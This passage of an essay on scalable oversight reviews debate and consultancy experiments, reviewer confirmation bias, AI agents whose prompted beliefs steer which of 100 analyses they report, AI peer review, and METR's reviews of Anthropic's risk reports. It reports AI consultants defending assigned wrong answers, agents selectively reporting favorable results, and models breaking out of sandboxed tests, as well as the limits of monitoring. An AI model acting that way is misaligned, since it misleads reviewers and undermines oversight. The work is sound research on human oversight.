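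Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each group who had done too well without help (84 percent on the exam questions and 89 percent on the stories), because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. Unlike real reviewers, the remaining participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which tactics worked. Even with this feedback, they were overconfident. On the exam questions, the four-person vote reached its maximum confidence of 99 percent on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81 percent of those answers were right.

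The first clear success for debate came a year later. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, people, many of them from New York University's debate team, did most of the arguing as stand-ins for future AI systems. Judges answered hard questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. The debaters had read the stories and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy, in which one person argued for an answer that was wrong half the time.

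Dishonest consultants fooled the judge in 40 percent of cases. In about half of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had not gotten the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote that evidence. But when GPT-4 argued instead of people, judges scored 78 percent with debate and 80 percent with consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 quoted the stories less usefully than people did and was bad at defending wrong answers.

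The judges in these debates lacked information more than expertise. They would have learned most of what the debaters knew by reading the story for half an hour, and could have learned the part that mattered from a well-chosen quotation. A health economist's advantage over a hospital manager is different, because both can read the same cost model but only the economist sees that an assumption is unrealistic.

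Later studies suggest that it matters whether the judge can see all the material. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), AI systems debated stories that the judges couldn't see, and debate again beat consultancy. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used weaker AI models as judges and added mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could read in full. Elasky and colleagues, who review both studies, report that debate helped much less, or not at all, when nothing was hidden from the judge. They think some of the earlier gains came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking.

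### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts of the 2022 chatbot experiment. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they did best when they asked the chatbot nothing. This is the opposite of what we would expect if cross-examining the chatbot had produced the right answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may often have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the others.

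A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. If a person knows the answers to a share *w* of the questions, and the AI is right on a share *a* of the rest, then

accuracy = *w* + (1 − *w*) × *a*

People alone scored 57 percent on questions with four options. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew about 43 percent of the answers. The chatbot was also right 57 percent of the time when asked directly. If people answered the questions they knew and took the chatbot's answer on the rest, they would score about 76 percent. Participants using the chatbot scored 75 percent, so this strategy could account for the whole gain, without anyone spotting a wrong answer to a question they couldn't have answered alone.

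This doesn't prove that participants used the strategy. The calculation assumes that the chatbot does equally well on the questions people find hard, which favors the chatbot. People also ask more about hard questions, so longer conversations would be associated with wrong answers even if every message helped. The strategy can't explain the story results, because nobody knew the answers to questions about a story they hadn't read. In that task, conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy. The story task is better evidence that a chatbot can help a non-expert, at least when it can point to a passage that the person can read.

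Even if people used the strategy, its benefit would disappear as AI improves. According to the formula, the person adds *w* × (1 − *a*) to the AI's accuracy. This gain was about 18 points in 2022. With an AI that is right 96 percent of the time, the same person would add less than 2 points. If they were wrong on one in twenty of the answers they thought they knew, they would do slightly worse than the AI alone.

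### Forty-eight questions in law, surgery and Lojban

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with questions that few participants could answer from memory. They recruited 106 British freelancers, who each judged 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery or Lojban, an artificial language built on formal logic.

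For every question, participants went through the same steps:

1. They stated how likely they thought each answer was. On average they started close to even odds.
2. They read an answer and explanation from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which they knew to be correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75 percent.
3. Half of them also received research guidance, a list of six questions that the same AI suggested looking into to check its answer.
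4. They stated their confidence again, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and gave a final verdict.

Participants without the guidance were right 74 percent of the time, and those with it 73 percent. Someone who accepted every AI answer would have been right 75 percent of the time. The participants must therefore have rejected at least one right answer, on average, for every wrong answer they corrected.

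Doing research also made participants more confident in the AI's answer when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what people already believe. An AI's explanation contains many statements, and most may be true even if the conclusion is false. Participants who confirmed some of these statements, or found nothing that contradicted the answer, took this as a sign that the AI was right. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

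Finding no contradiction is good evidence that an answer is right only if the search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. Suppose a judge is 75 percent sure of an answer. If the search would expose one wrong answer in ten and never cast doubt on a right one, finding nothing should raise the judge's confidence only to 77 percent. If it would expose nine in ten, confidence should rise to 97 percent. A judge who weighed the evidence correctly would on average become less sure of wrong answers, because the contradictions found would lower confidence by more than the searches that found nothing raised it. The participants became more confident in wrong answers, so they were treating their searches as stronger evidence than they were.

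The guidance might have worked better if the suggested questions had been better. Experts judged that only 39 percent of the questions suggested for the 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. Even among the questions the AI had marked as high priority, only 55 percent were. A person who doesn't know the subject can't easily tell which suggestions are worth spending twenty minutes on.

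The research helped somewhat, since participants moved toward the AI's answer less strongly when it was wrong. Participants who reported legal, medical or language-construction experience did not do detectably better. This is only weak evidence against the value of expertise, because the experience was self-reported and each kind was relevant to only some questions.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people could chat with an AI about similar questions. The AI alone was right 75 percent of the time, people who chatted with it 69 percent, and those who first read AI-written arguments for both answers 73 percent. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong, which matter most to a reviewer.

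### Why deference is the baseline to beat

A reviewer who accepts everything catches no errors and raises no false alarms, so the work is exactly as accurate after the review as before. This kind of review costs almost nothing. If a debate or a checklist leaves at least as many errors, an organization has paid for it without getting a more accurate analysis.

Many debate experiments use a baseline that is much easier to beat, in which the consultant is assigned a wrong answer half the time. A judge who always defers to that consultant scores 50 percent, so a procedure that scores 70 percent can look impressive. But when an AI is right 96 percent of the time, a judge who scores 90 percent does worse than one who accepts every answer. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend open consultancy as a baseline, in which the AI argues for its own answer rather than an assigned one. They knew of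 no published test in which a procedure had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading AI model.

Assigning wrong answers half the time is still useful, because it gives researchers plenty of errors to study and imitates an AI that is trying to mislead. If an AI system were honest on routine claims and deceptive on a few important ones, its average accuracy would be a poor reason to trust it on those few. Deference is the right baseline for ordinary mistakes, but a health service worried about deliberate deception would also want to know how well judges do when the AI argues for something false.

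A non-expert can also make a useful contribution that doesn't show up in accuracy. Suppose participants in the 48-question experiment had corrected 4 of the 12 wrong answers and rejected 4 of the 36 right ones. Their score would have stayed at 75 percent. But half of the eight answers they rejected would have been wrong, compared with a quarter of all the answers. An expert with time to check only eight answers should check those. A hospital manager's doubts could be worth passing on to an expert even if they aren't reliable enough to overrule the AI.

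Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) that combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination usually did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually lowered its performance. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no detectable average disadvantage. Still, the pattern suggests checking whether reviewers are better than the AI at a particular kind of claim before letting them overrule it.

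### Debates for people who start out wrong

Unlike the judges of the science-fiction debates, who had no prior opinion about the stories, reviewers often have an opinion beforehand. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debate can correct such opinions. They ran five experiments on ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, lab-grown embryo models and supersonic aircraft, and kept the answers of 507 of the roughly 690 people they recruited.

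Each person first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. The researchers kept the number of people who chose the true statement about equal to the number who chose the false one, so that a debate could both correct people and mislead them. Participants then chose between two specific statements. In the aircraft example, the true one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that it had only paid for exploratory research and had concluded that such flights weren't viable.

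In the main debate experiment, 92 people chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The share of people who picked the true statement rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. Nineteen people switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way.

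Consultancy did not help. Among the 80 people who questioned a single AI system assigned to one of the statements, accuracy went from 51 to 49 percent, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 percent. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68 percent. An organization that gave its reviewers only a persuasive AI to question could therefore create false assurance without reducing errors.

The gain from debate is encouraging, but 57.6 percent is far from reliable. If 92 people guessed at random between two options, they would do at least that well about 9 percent of the time. The improvement looks large partly because participants started below 50 percent. They started that low because the researchers had written false statements that would appeal to people with the mistaken general belief. Among the people who held that belief, accuracy rose from 20 to 44 percent, so most of them still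 chose the false statement after seeing an equally capable AI argue against it.

Combining judges' votes improved accuracy somewhat. The researchers took 216 people from three of the experiments and sorted them afterwards into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. A majority vote picked the true statement in 62.5 percent of the groups, and a vote weighted by each person's confidence did so in 65.3 percent, up from 45.8 percent before the debate. The weighted vote was right in only two more groups than the simple majority. Some improvement is expected from combining votes alone, since a majority of three independent judges who are each right 58 percent of the time is right about 62 percent of the time. In a separate experiment, letting people discuss the debate for several minutes did not raise their accuracy further.

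In the debate experiments, judges' confidence helped predict whether they were right. Judges who were at least 85 percent confident after the debate were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all the judges in that analysis. But only 28 percent of judges were that confident.

Participants weren't allowed to look anything up, so they had to decide from about 600 words of argument. A hospital manager who can open the trial paper might do better, as the story readers did in 2022. But each question required only one fact, while a cost model requires a chain of reasoning. No specialist had checked the statements, so the answer key could contain mistakes.

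### Judges who check and judges who summarize

AI judges are a poor substitute for people, but researchers can run thousands of trials with them and read how they reached each verdict. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped in three of the five pairings they tested, and in all three the judge checked what the critic said. Their baseline was open consultancy, which doesn't force the AI to lie, so the improvement did not come simply from removing an AI that had to.

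In those three pairings, the critic cut the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge's rate of rejecting right answers stayed about the same.

In one of the two unsuccessful pairings, the judge did its own checking in 82 percent of its correct verdicts when it heard only the AI defending its answer, but in 31 percent when a critic joined in. With a critic present, the judge summarized what the two sides had said instead of working on the problem. In a summary that also covers mathematics problems, Elasky and colleagues report that the judges in the unsuccessful pairings made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check. More argument would not have helped them. In the successful pairings, letting both sides reply to each other almost never changed the verdict, so a single critique worked as well as a full debate.

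Carro and colleagues also found that debate can make a weak judge less accurate. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, chose the true statement 72 percent of the time before reading the debates and 48 percent afterwards. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent on the same kind of question. We can't infer from these results how people would behave, but they suggest that a judge needs some ability of its own to benefit from help.

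*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots at New York University that tested whether people with no programming experience could judge claims about code. The five judges saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and chose which output the program would produce. Each pilot had ten debates and ten consultancies. Judges were right in 80 percent of the debates in both pilots, and in 100 percent of the consultancies in the first and 90 percent in the second.

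With ten sessions of each kind, these differences mean very little. The researchers dropped the study because the AI systems, GPT-4 Turbo and then Claude 3 Opus, were too bad at lying. One program counted sentences that begin with the word "I", and the input was "Hello world", so the answer was plainly 0. The AI assigned to defend the answer 1 said that the input met the condition in an abstract sense. The judge didn't need to understand the code to notice that the AI was being evasive. In consultancy, this evasiveness revealed that the AI was defending a wrong answer, but a reviewer can't count on such a clue. Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as consultants became more capable, because the judges agreed with the consultants more often.

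The judges also had a search engine but seldom used it. Several searched for a variable name from the program. Programmers can choose almost any name, so such a search is unlikely to explain what the program does. The non-programmers could read the search results but didn't know what to ask. Collins had picked up that kind of knowledge from his years among physicists.

### Rejecting an answer and finding its flaw

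Most of these experiments counted a judge as right for picking the right option, whatever the reason, so someone flipping a coin would get about half the questions right without finding any errors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) scored separately whether a reviewer noticed that a solution was flawed and whether the reviewer could say what the flaw was. It used detailed solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, with expert notes on what was wrong with the flawed ones.

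Most of the reviewers were AI models, but some tests included human experts. On AI-written answers to medical exam questions, a clinician identified the flaw in 34 percent of the flawed answers, while the best AI model identified it in 80 percent. Programmers who judged arguments about code distinguished sound arguments from unsound ones well, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But they named the right problem in only 60 percent of the unsound arguments, and in 26 percent of those that reached the right verdict for a wrong reason.

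The experts may have been better than these figures suggest. A solution can have more than one fault, two people may describe the same fault differently, and an AI model decided whether the descriptions matched. The medical answer key also drew on several clinicians, so a single clinician was at a disadvantage.

In the drug report, a hospital manager might reject the figure of £32,000 per QALY because the model gives less weight to future years of health, which is normal practice. If the figure is actually wrong because the model assumes a lasting benefit when the drug's benefit fades, an experiment with two options would still count the manager's verdict as correct. But the health service would send the report back with the wrong complaint. The AI might then explain the weighting, leave that assumption in place, and get the manager's approval the second time.

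### Judges of graded expertise

None of these studies tests the same procedure on judges with different levels of expertise, so they can't show how much of the missing knowledge a debate or a critic replaces. Bowman and colleagues excluded two people who were much more knowledgeable or skilled than the others. The other hints conflict. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people who were less confident beforehand gained about four points more from debate, though the difference could be due to chance. Among AI judges, however, some of the weakest gained nothing. Near-experts also readily deferred to an AI judge, which is another reason to doubt that help works equally well for everyone.

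A proper test could use the drug report's cost model. Hospital managers, health economists from other fields and economists who have modeled lung disease would review the same models with the same planted errors. Some would work alone and others with a critic, and all would have to name the flaw. The AI's accuracy alone would show how well reviewers would do if they simply deferred to it. The table gives two invented outcomes, with the same false-alarm rate throughout.

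| Reviewer | Detection rate alone | With a critic, if help replaces expertise | With a critic, if help requires expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital manager | 30% | 80% | 35% |
| Health economist from another field | 60% | 85% | 80% |
| Economist who has modeled lung disease | 90% | 92% | 95% |

If the results looked like the third column, the health service could let managers check most cost models and save its specialists for a few. If they looked like the last column, managers would still miss about two-thirds of the errors. The economist from another field would benefit most, because they would understand good objections they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

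## What a reviewer cannot see in a finished report

An economist who has modeled lung disease for years can still review only the cost model she is given. If the AI system built forty versions and submitted the one with the lowest cost estimate, that version might contain no mistakes, and the report would not have to mention the other thirty-nine. Expertise helps a reviewer, or a critic reading the same report, find a problem only if the problem has left some trace in the report.

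Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called the underlying problem the garden of forking paths. A dataset usually allows many reasonable analyses, and researchers who choose among them as they go can arrive at a striking result without cheating or making a technical error.

### A hundred analyses and one report

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) used AI agents to observe this. They chose four disputed questions: the effects of immigration on support for the welfare state, coffee on health, social media on teenagers' mental health, and the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body weight. For each question, all the agents analyzed the same data, but half started with one belief and half with the opposing one.

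1. A short paragraph gave the agent its belief, for example that immigration undermines support for welfare. The agent also had to analyze the data rigorously, and nobody told it to reach a particular result.
2. The agent ran ten analyses, looked at the results and designed ten more, until it had 100.
3. It picked one of the 100 as its finding.
4. A second agent repaired technical faults in the chosen analysis, and a third, which used a different company's model, passed or failed it.

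Twenty agents per belief on each of four questions produced 160 reports, and the AI reviewer passed 137. The conclusions in those 137 reports followed the agents' beliefs on every question. On immigration, Miao and colleagues compared the agents with 42 teams of human researchers who had analyzed the same survey. For each one-point rise in the immigrant share, the estimates of pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points of welfare support. The agents' estimates differed by 2.0 points. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relationship, a gap of 0.8 points remained.

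The agents' logs show how the gap arose. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical average results. The averages then moved apart round by round through exploration, in which each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next. For example, two agents found about the same weak negative link between immigration and welfare support. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence for its view, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and planned an analysis to remove them. Selection widened the gap, since the analysis an agent chose to report was closer to its belief than its average result in the tenth round. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially on every question.

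The experiment's setup made it easy for the agents' beliefs to influence their analyses. The instructions for each round began by telling the agent to recall its perspective, and they required 100 analyses whether or not the question needed them. An agent given a plain request might be less biased. But a company that describes its product's benefits before asking an AI system to evaluate the product has written a similar prompt, perhaps unintentionally.

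### What the statisticians saw

Miao and colleagues also had people with PhD-level statistical training review 40 of the 160 analyses, with three reviewers for each. At least two of the three passed 31 of the 40. The reviewers read the research question, a description of the data and a summary of the analysis, which covered the outcome, the measure of immigration, the countries and years, the control variables, the model and the method for calculating uncertainty. They didn't know that an AI had done the work or what belief it had started with, and they saw none of the 99 analyses it had set aside.

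The reviewers had to decide whether a competent researcher could defend the analysis, and they were instructed not to fail it for an unusual but reasonable choice. So they weren't wrong to pass a selected analysis. The summary would have read the same if the agent had run only that analysis.

It is less clear that the 31 analyses were sound. The reviewers' agreement was only 0.30 on Gwet's AC1, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

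AC1 = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

*A* is the share of cases in which two reviewers gave the same verdict, and *C* is the share expected by chance. For a pass-or-fail verdict, *C* is 2*π*(1 − *π*), where *π* is the share of passes. Here *π* was 0.69, so *C* is about 0.43, and an AC1 of 0.30 means that two reviewers agreed in roughly 60 percent of cases.

Two people who each passed 69 percent of the analyses at random would agree 57 percent of the time. (AC1 assumes less chance agreement than this to avoid a problem with an older measure, Cohen's kappa, which can be misleadingly low when most verdicts are the same.) A majority of three such people would pass about 77 percent of the analyses, and a majority of the real reviewers passed 78 percent. The verdicts may therefore reflect how lenient the reviewers were more than which analyses deserved to pass. Some of the reviewers probably lacked expertise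 as well as information.

A specialist might also have become suspicious from the summary alone. Analyses that measured immigration by the number of foreign-born residents mostly gave negative results, while those that used yearly migration tended to give positive ones, and the pro-immigration agents favored yearly migration. Miao and colleagues trained a program to predict the direction of a result from the analytical choices, and it ranked a positive analysis above a negative one 92 percent of the time. Someone who knew this literature well could have learned the same patterns and suspected that an agent had chosen its measure for the result it would give, but they would have needed the log to find out.

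Nobody gave a second group of reviewers the logs, so the study doesn't measure how much the logs would have helped.

### How unusual is the reported result?

Miao and colleagues propose a number, the m-value (short for "multiverse value"), for judging a reported result against the analyses that someone could have run instead. The more familiar p-value keeps the analysis fixed, and is the chance that new data would give a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. The m-value keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis:

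*m* = 2 × min(*L*, *H*)

*L* is the share of defensible analyses whose result is at or below the reported one, and *H* is the share whose result is at or above it. We double the smaller share because a result can be extreme in either direction.

Suppose the drug report's 21 percent pooled reduction in hospital admissions comes from one of many reasonable ways to combine the six trials. AI agents try 100 of these, half counting every admission and half counting only each patient's first. Five of the analyses that count every admission give a reduction of 21 percent or more, and none of the other 95 do. *H* is then 5 in 100 and *m* is 0.10, so the reported figure is on the high side but not remarkable.

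Suppose the agents happen to prefer first admissions and count every admission in only 20 of the 100 analyses. At the same rate of one in ten, two analyses reach 21 percent, and *m* falls to 0.04. If they count every admission in 80 analyses, eight reach 21 percent, and *m* rises to 0.16. The trials and the reported figure are the same in every case. Anyone who treats values of *m* below 0.05 as a warning would question the report when *m* is 0.04 and accept it in the other two cases.

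The m-value depends on which alternatives go into the comparison and how often each appears, and deciding that takes expertise. If a lung physician explains that repeat admissions are what wear patients down, analyses that ignore those admissions don't belong in the comparison. A low m-value also can't show that a result is wrong, because the best analysis may be one that few people think of.

For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues had agents with positive, negative or no stated beliefs produce the alternative analyses, and kept the 4,392 that passed AI review. The middle 95 percent of these ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. Rebuilding the set with another company's model changed little, and 93 percent of the human analyses stayed on the same side of the 0.05 m-value threshold. However, two models trained on much the same literature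 may both follow its conventions.

If the human teams had picked their analyses at random from this set, 5 percent would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5 percent did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40 percent for the human teams and 17 percent for the agents. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. Some of the excess may have a different cause, since about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried.

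### Errors made by deleting text

A report of a selected result can look complete, whereas other reports are missing something that readers can notice if they know where to look. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, much as Schroter and colleagues had done with medical trials, and gave the papers to AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The models found the first set of errors too easily, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting text as well as altering it. One deletion removed a statistical step that a meta-analysis needs, and another removed the sentence explaining how the main measure was calculated.

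The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and all seven errors they missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had cut the statements about preregistration and about reporting every measure and exclusion. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried several measures and published the one that worked, but no system pointed this out.

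Litvak does not report how many of the 100 errors were deletions, so the detection rate for deletions is unknown. No one checked whether the systems' other comments were correct. The eleven systems in the ranking made 3,641 comments, about 364 per paper, and anyone relying on the pooled result would have to sort through them. An AI model decided which comments matched a planted error, and Litvak only spot-checked the errors. No human reviewers took the same test.

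Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about unreported measures, which suggests that these misses were partly failures of expertise or attention. A list of questions can help with such failures, as it helped the novices in Chauvin and colleagues' experiment. But a reviewer who asks whether the authors tried other measures still needs a truthful answer or a record that shows whether they did.

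### The examples that Anthropic withheld

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and developers' claims about their safety, has reviewed a fuller version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) than the redacted one published in August. The report argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Part of the argument is that Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of the models and would probably catch dangerous behavior.

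*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed the internal version of the company's argument. That version included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards.

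The reviewers had the same expertise whichever version they read, so it was the extra material that changed their view of the monitoring. This is better evidence than the Miao study that information matters, although it is one case, and the public can't examine the examples to see whether they justify the change. Jurkovic and colleagues were still reading a report that Anthropic had written. They did not have the underlying records, and they weren't confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk.

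METR had much more access for its next review, which covered the risk that AI systems will speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July. But after seeing a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive unpublished data, they thought the company's models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

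The judgment was still difficult with more records. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers advance faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where they are relying on METR's word.

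In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues against relying on anybody's word about the risk of losing control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring it and safety standards can't develop from judgments whose basis is hidden. An auditor of company accounts can work in private because public rules specify what the accounts must contain. Anthropic's worry that openness would help competitors is legitimate, but it applies to few of the analyses that an ordinary organization commissions. A health service would lose little by publishing every cost model its AI system tried.

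### The records behind each claim

What the reviewer needs depends on how the AI could have reached the claim. The last column of the table gives invented examples of what a reviewer might find in the records.

| Claim in the drug report | What the reviewer should receive with it | What this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 18 percent fewer hospital admissions | The trial paper, the trial's registration, and the log of sources the AI opened | The AI read a less favorable trial and did not cite it |
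| Pooled reduction of 21 percent | The trial data, and every pooled analysis the AI ran, with results | 21 percent was the highest of forty results |
| A four-point improvement that patients notice | The raw questionnaire scores, and the other studies of what patients notice | The AI cited the study with the lowest threshold |
| £32,000 per QALY | Earlier versions of the model, with the cost each one gave | The lifelong benefit first appeared after a version came out above £35,000 |
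| The service should fund the drug | The full instructions to the AI | Someone had asked for the case in favor of funding |

The instructions also matter for the other four claims, because those given to the agents in the Miao study differed only in one paragraph, which stated a belief. The instructions are usually also the shortest record and the easiest to read.

A formal proof needs far fewer of these records because failed attempts don't weaken a finished proof, whereas a statistical result chosen from 1,000 attempts is much weaker evidence than the same result from a single planned analysis. The reviewer of a proof mainly needs the original request, to check whether the formal statement matches its intended meaning.

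### What it costs to read the logs

A statistician who spent three minutes on each of an agent's 100 analyses would need five hours to check one reported number. A chart of all 100 results in order takes a minute to read and would show whether the reported one is at either end of the range. Miao and colleagues spent about $100 on the whole reference set for the immigration question, so for many analyses the computing is cheap compared with the reviewer's time.

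A log can help an expert judge an analysis, but a hospital manager may get little from it because interpreting it takes skill. When the pro-immigration agent questioned its first result and decided to adjust for differences between countries, it gave a reason that many good statisticians would accept. An inexperienced reviewer might think the agent was fishing for a better answer, or might accept any change that comes with a technical explanation. To judge whether a change is justified, the reviewer has to know what the analysis should look like, and should also check whether the agent was equally critical of results that favored its position.

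Logs can also be too long for anyone to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While assembling records to share with METR, staff came across a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed more than 70 working years. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, but that conclusion depends on an AI system's reading of records that people mostly have not read.

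A complete log may still cover only one of several runs. Each agent in the Miao study took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so a drug manufacturer could run twenty, choose the report it liked best and submit it with an accurate log of that run. To rule this out, the health service would have to run the analysis itself or obtain the AI provider's record of every run.

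## How to match reviewers to the claims in an analysis

Even if the health service obtains every log, a manager still has to choose who reads them. The manager can't judge a cost model but has to pick someone who can. Socrates raises the same problem in Plato's *Charmides* when he wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

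Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
2. agreement from other experts;
3. assessments by people who know the field, including credentials;
4. signs of interest or bias;
5. track records.

Novices usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman counts answering them all as a modest sign of greater expertise, though he warns that a well-coached witness can sound just as quick. A manager could collect this kind of evidence by having two candidates review the same old cost model and reply to each other's comments.

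Agreement from a second expert may be worth nothing. Suppose one reviewer has approved a claim and a second then approves it too. The second approval multiplies the odds that the claim is right by

P(second approves, if the first approved and the claim is right) / P(second approves, if the first approved and the claim is wrong)

If the second reviewer trusts the first and approves 95 percent of both the right and the wrong claims the first approved, the ratio of the two rates is 1, and the second approval doesn't change the odds that a claim is right. If the second reviewer approves 95 percent of the right claims but only 50 percent of the wrong ones, the ratio is 1.9, and the second approval raises a claim's chance of being right from 90 percent to about 94 percent. So reviewers should probably record their verdicts before they see anyone else's. Goldman adds that a reviewer who has read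 a colleague's reasons can still contribute by looking for objections the colleague missed.

Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs in which 38 percent of nonprofit-funded analyses reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole difference, because companies may mainly fund analyses of drugs they expect to do well. Still, a manager who knows no economics can ask candidates who has paid them.

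Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Novices can grade some of an expert's past answers because those answers become easy to check later. Few people can work out today whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. Once novices have identified a few reliable experts this way, they can ask those experts about others. However, a forecast of a drug's benefit over twenty years can't be checked in time to help anyone choose a reviewer.

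### Experts outside their field

A manager may assign a real expert claims outside their field, and the expert may not object. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, argues that experts often judge matters beyond their expertise without noticing. Some cases are obvious, like Linus Pauling on vitamin C. More often, experts cross a boundary because the question spans several fields. Ballantyne's example is the cause of the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous. Answering that question takes evidence from paleontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, but a specialist in any one of these can offer an answer that sounds complete.

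Experts also overestimate how well their skills carry over to other fields. Ballantyne describes an experiment in which historians and high school students interpreted conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington. Specialists in American history did better than other historians, who did better than the students. General training helped but didn't replace knowledge of the period. Like Kahneman and Klein, Ballantyne warns that people often can't tell when they lack the knowledge to judge something. He infers that the problem is widespread from how many questions now span fields, and doesn't count experts' mistakes.

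He recommends that experts either learn the other field or answer only the part of the question that falls within their own. They can also make an answer conditional. For example, a health economist could sign the statement "If the benefit lasts for life, the drug costs £32,000 per QALY," and leave a lung physician to judge whether the benefit lasts that long.

Splitting a question doesn't always work, because each part may still span several fields. Estimates of how long the benefit lasts depend on the biology of the disease and on how the trial's statisticians handled data from patients who dropped out. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers allow, but that outsiders must also know how and to whom to defer. A review form could encourage reviewers to defer by asking which claims they couldn't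 check and who could.

### Five claims and one signature

To see how much a mismatch can matter, suppose each of the drug report's five claims has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. (The recommendation counts as right if the drug meets the service's published funding rules.) The chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the chance of at least one error is 41 percent.

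A lung physician then signs the whole report. Assume the physician raises no false alarms, catches 80 percent of errors in the claims about the main trial and the breathlessness score, and catches 10 percent of errors in the other three. Without false alarms, the earlier formula for the chance that a signed-off claim is wrong shortens to

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

The chance of error is 0.02 / 0.92, or 2.2 percent, for each of the physician's two strong claims and 0.09 / 0.99, or 9.1 percent, for each of the other three. The chance that all five are right is therefore 0.978² × 0.909³, or 72 percent, and the chance of at least one error is 28 percent.

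The table shows what happens as other people take over the physician's weak claims, each catching 80 percent of the errors in one claim.

| Who reviews the report | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 41% |
| The physician reviews all five claims | 28% |
| A statistician takes over the pooled estimate | 23% |
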